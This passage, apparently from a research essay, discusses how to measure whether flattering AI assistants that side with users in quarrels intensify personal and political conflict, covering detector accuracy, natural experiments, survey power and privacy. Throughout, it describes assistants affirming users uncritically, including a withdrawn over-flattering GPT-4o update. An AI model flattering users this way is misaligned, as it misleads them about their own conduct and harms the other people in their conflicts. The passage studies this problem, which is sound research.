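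Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested an open-source detector of the type Wang's team used. Given one AI passage and one human passage, it rated the AI passage as more machine-like only 40 to 78% of the time, depending on the genre and the AI model; random guessing would be right 50% of the time. According to BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago summary of the study, the detector wrongly flagged roughly 30 to 78% of human passages as AI-written.

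The "AI-assisted" comments in Wang's study may just be long and conventionally written. A longer reply has more chances to repeat a phrase from the post above it. Someone who writes three paragraphs under an article about gas prices will probably mention gas prices, and so look conservative regardless of her views on them.

Commercial detectors are much better. Epoch AI tested three of them on human writing, plain AI text and AI text that imitated a particular author. The Decoder reports that they missed at most 0.7% of the plain AI text but far more of the imitations. Commercial detectors also lose accuracy on passages of fewer than 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, and comments in Wang's sample average 34 words. No detector could identify replies that people write in their own words after asking an assistant about a post.

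### Forums change without AI

Comparing a forum with itself a year earlier can also mislead, because forums change for many reasons. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) examined whether people had stopped asking strangers for advice. Earlier estimates ranged from a 25% fall in activity to no fall at all. The study compared 26 advice communities over the same months with 90 hobby communities, whose members had less reason to turn to a chatbot.

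They then repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when the true effect had to be zero. They often found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because different kinds of community were already growing or shrinking at different rates. One of their own results would have looked convincing without this check. Posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18.3% relative to the hobby groups, with a p-value of 0.002, but they had already been falling by about 18% a year.

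At the real release date, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1%, and the margin of error ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%. Wang's team also tested three false release dates. Repeating their analysis at several dozen false dates, for hostility as well as slant, would show whether the winter of 2022–23 was unusual.

Ibrahim and Zaki also compare how the average AI-detector score changed in the two kinds of community, instead of labeling individual posts as human- or machine-written. This is safer because any constant error in the detector cancels out.

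With 26 advice communities, even this careful design could reliably detect only a decline of about 14% or more. Adding more months wouldn't help, because most of the noise comes from each community changing slowly in its own way. The same is likely true of towns, courts and countries, so an early-warning system needs to compare many separate places rather than rely on a long record from one.

### Comparing the indicators

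The table compares six possible indicators. The ratings are rough judgements, since nobody has tested these measures for this purpose.

| Indicator | How soon it could move | Noise | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmation rates in conversations about conflicts | Days | Low, if the scoring stays the same | Direct, but it measures replies and not conflict |
| Panel surveys of apology and estrangement | Months | Moderate | Good, if they also ask about AI use |
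| Feeling thermometers | Months to years | High, especially around elections | Weak |
| Complaints and tribunal claims | Months | High: layoffs, fees, changes in the law | Moderate where claimants must disclose AI use |
| Divorce filings | A year or more | High: changes in the law, housing costs | Weak |
| Political violence | Years | Very high | Very weak |

Affirmation rates would give the earliest warning. Companies could measure them in real conversations, or outsiders could send assistants the same set of quarrels every month. The most useful figures would be how often an assistant takes the user's side, how often it mentions how the other person might see things, and how often it tells both people they did nothing wrong when each gives their own version. For political grievances, another useful figure would be how often it expresses contempt for the user's opponents.

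Tests run by outsiders are easier to repeat and compare, but they usually leave out the assistant's memory of past conversations. An assistant may also answer differently on its website than through the API that researchers use. The scoring must stay constant too. If researchers replace the AI model that rates the replies, they should rescore a stored sample of old replies with the new one. Otherwise, differences between the two rating models will look like changes in the assistants.

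A rise in affirmation would only be a warning of possible harm. To find out whether people's quarrels are changing, researchers would have to ask people about them. They could run a panel survey, asking the same people every few months whether they had had a serious quarrel, whom they had talked to about it, who first tried to make up and whether the two were on speaking terms. The answers would also show whether people who turned to AI would otherwise have talked to a frank friend, a loyal friend or nobody.

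Someone like Dana might not report that she owed an apology if her assistant had persuaded her that she didn't, so it would help to interview the other person as well. Germany's family panel, pairfam, interviewed people every year from 2008 to 2022 and also surveyed many of their partners.

Feeling thermometers have a long history, but the longest American series comes from a study that normally runs only in presidential election years, when feelings are unusually strong. Complaint counts respond faster, but they include both people who are surer of their case and people who only found the form easier to fill in.

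Divorce statistics are worse early indicators. England and Wales introduced no-fault divorce in April 2022, less than eight months before ChatGPT came out, so a simple comparison of filings before and after the release would mostly measure the effect of the new law. Divorces can also come years after the quarrels that caused them, and some leave people safer.

Political violence is the most important outcome but the least useful early indicator. Suppose violent incidents rose by 9%, the same increase as for extremely hostile people in the earlier bell-curve example. Even if incidents were independent, comparing two years would reliably detect that rise only in a country with at least about 2,000 incidents a year. The required number is higher in practice because attacks inspire imitators and cluster around elections.

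### How many people a survey would need

In the earlier bell-curve example, affirming one person in ten raised average hostility by 0.02 SD. To detect a difference of d standard deviations between two survey waves of different people, each wave needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

respondents. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. With d = 0.02, this comes to 15.68 / 0.0004, or about 39,000 people per wave. For a shift of 0.0025 SD, which an earlier example gave for AI that replaces nearly as loyal friends, each wave would need about 2.5 million.

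Interviewing the same people twice reduces the required number of respondents by four fifths, to about 7,800, if their answers in the two waves have a correlation of 0.8. Adding a control group increases the number. A difference-in-differences comparison of two countries, with different people in each wave, would need about 78,000 respondents per country in each wave, or more than 310,000 interviews in total.

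Much of the difficulty in detecting an effect comes from averaging over people whom AI never affirmed. In this example, the effect among those it did affirm is 0.2 SD, which takes only about 390 people in each group to detect. Because one person in ten is exposed, the average effect is a tenth as large and the sample must be a hundred times larger. It therefore makes sense to look first among people who take their quarrels to AI. But these people may have had more quarrels to begin with, so comparing them with everyone else would be misleading unless the assistants were assigned at random.

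A large sample also doesn't separate an effect of AI from the existing trend in polarization. If thermometer ratings have a standard deviation of about 25 degrees, a shift of 0.02 SD is half a degree, roughly how much affective polarization in the United States rises in an ordinary year. A survey of 39,000 people might detect that change without showing whether AI caused it.

### Updates, outages and bans

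Sudden changes in what AI does, or in who can use it, help separate its effects from slow trends. OpenAI released an unusually flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. If a survey had already been running, researchers could have compared ChatGPT users with users of other assistants before, during and after the update. A permanent panel answering short weekly questions would be ready for the next such update, though a few days is only long enough to affect quick decisions, such as whether to send someone a message that evening.

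AI outages are brief, but they could show what people do without AI. If an assistant goes down for an evening and people call their friends more or post more in relationship forums, those are probably what AI usually replaces. If people don't turn to anyone or anything else, many users may have no one else they would tell.

A longer interruption began on Friday 31 March 2023, when ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy after the country's data protection authority acted against it. Several researchers used the ban to study programmers. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) compares the four working days before the ban with the first four after it began. The comparison stops there because the next day was Good Friday, a public holiday in the countries studied.

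Italians also found ways around the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports that programmers' output recovered relatively quickly. There were more Google searches about VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and more use of hard-to-block connections to Tor, a network that does the same.

*Beyond Code* (2025) explains that counting everyone in Italy as cut off understates the effect of losing access, because some people got around the ban. If 40% of users did so, for example, a true effect of 10% would appear as 6%. A study of conflict would have the same problem. It would also have a more serious one, because few people were discussing their relationships with ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and those who depended on it most had the best reason to get around the ban. A similar ban now would be more informative, but people could also switch to another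 assistant.

Companies often release a feature in some countries or to some customers first, which avoids some of these difficulties. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on paying users' past conversations, but not at first in the European Union or Britain. If memory makes assistants side with users more often, conflicts might have changed earlier in places that got the feature first.

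Companies don't choose at random where to release a feature first. European countries had to wait because their privacy laws differ from those of the United States, and they differ in many other ways too. Researchers should first run the same comparison at dates before the release, as Ibrahim and Zaki did, to see how large a difference appears without it. Releasing features in randomly chosen towns or regions would be better still, and would cost companies little.

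### Longer randomized trials

A trial that randomly assigns people to different assistants avoids most of these problems. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is a good model, but it was too small and too short to give early warning. With about 340 people in each of its four groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.21 SD between any two groups. Detecting half that difference would take about four times as many people.

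A longer trial could run for a year and change the assistant that participants already use, with memory switched on, so that they bring it their own quarrels as they arise. One group would keep the ordinary version, and the other would get a version that asks about the other person's side before commenting. Asking people to consent to this would be easier to justify than asking them to consent to a more flattering assistant. Participants who had used ordinary assistants for years might be slow to change, so the trial should also include new users.

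The trial should record what people do as well as what they say. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes an experiment in which Reddit users who had posted toxic comments talked to a chatbot that tried to change their behaviour. For the following month, the researchers tracked how toxic the users' comments were and whether moderators removed any, and found no significant difference from a control group. In a trial on quarrels, researchers could similarly check whether participants had contacted the other person, and ask that person how the two were getting along.

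Researchers would have to randomize whole communities to measure an effect on a society. If only one person gets a franker assistant, the trial won't show what happens when another person has one too, or when everyone in her tenants' group does. Companies could give the franker version to everyone in half of a large set of towns, then compare surveys and tribunal claims across all the towns. The number of towns would matter more than the number of residents, because each town changes over time in its own way. A trial in 200 medium-sized towns would therefore be much stronger than one in ten large cities.

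### What companies publish and what privacy allows

Companies already analyse users' conversations and publish some of the results. In 2025, OpenAI and a group of economists used automated classifiers to sort about a million ChatGPT messages without any researcher reading them. About 2% concerned relationships or personal reflection. Anthropic reported the same year that Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of conversations in which people sought support or advice. These studies were occasional and used different definitions. No company seems to publish regular figures on how often its assistant takes the user's side in a conflict.

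Such a series would need little data. If a company scored 10,000 randomly chosen conversations about conflicts each month, the sampling error on the affirmation rate would be at most about one percentage point either way. That is enough to detect a two-point change from one month to the next. The company could use an AI model to score the conversations, then delete them and release only the totals. Outside auditors could check the scoring on invented conversations or on real ones that users had agreed to share.

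Finding out what happened after a conversation is much harder. Someone has to link Dana's chats to her later survey answers, and those chats may reveal her health, sex life or politics, which European law protects especially strictly. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to some data from very large platforms and search engines, but it was designed mainly for content that circulates online, not private conversations with an assistant.

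With Dana's consent, a company could compute a few numbers from her conversations, such as how often the assistant took her side, and send researchers only those. The researchers could then compare the numbers with her survey answers without seeing what she wrote. Sending the conversations with her name removed would protect her less, because anyone who knows the flat could easily recognize a story about nine nights, a guest and a wifi password. It would also share information about Lee, who hasn't consented.
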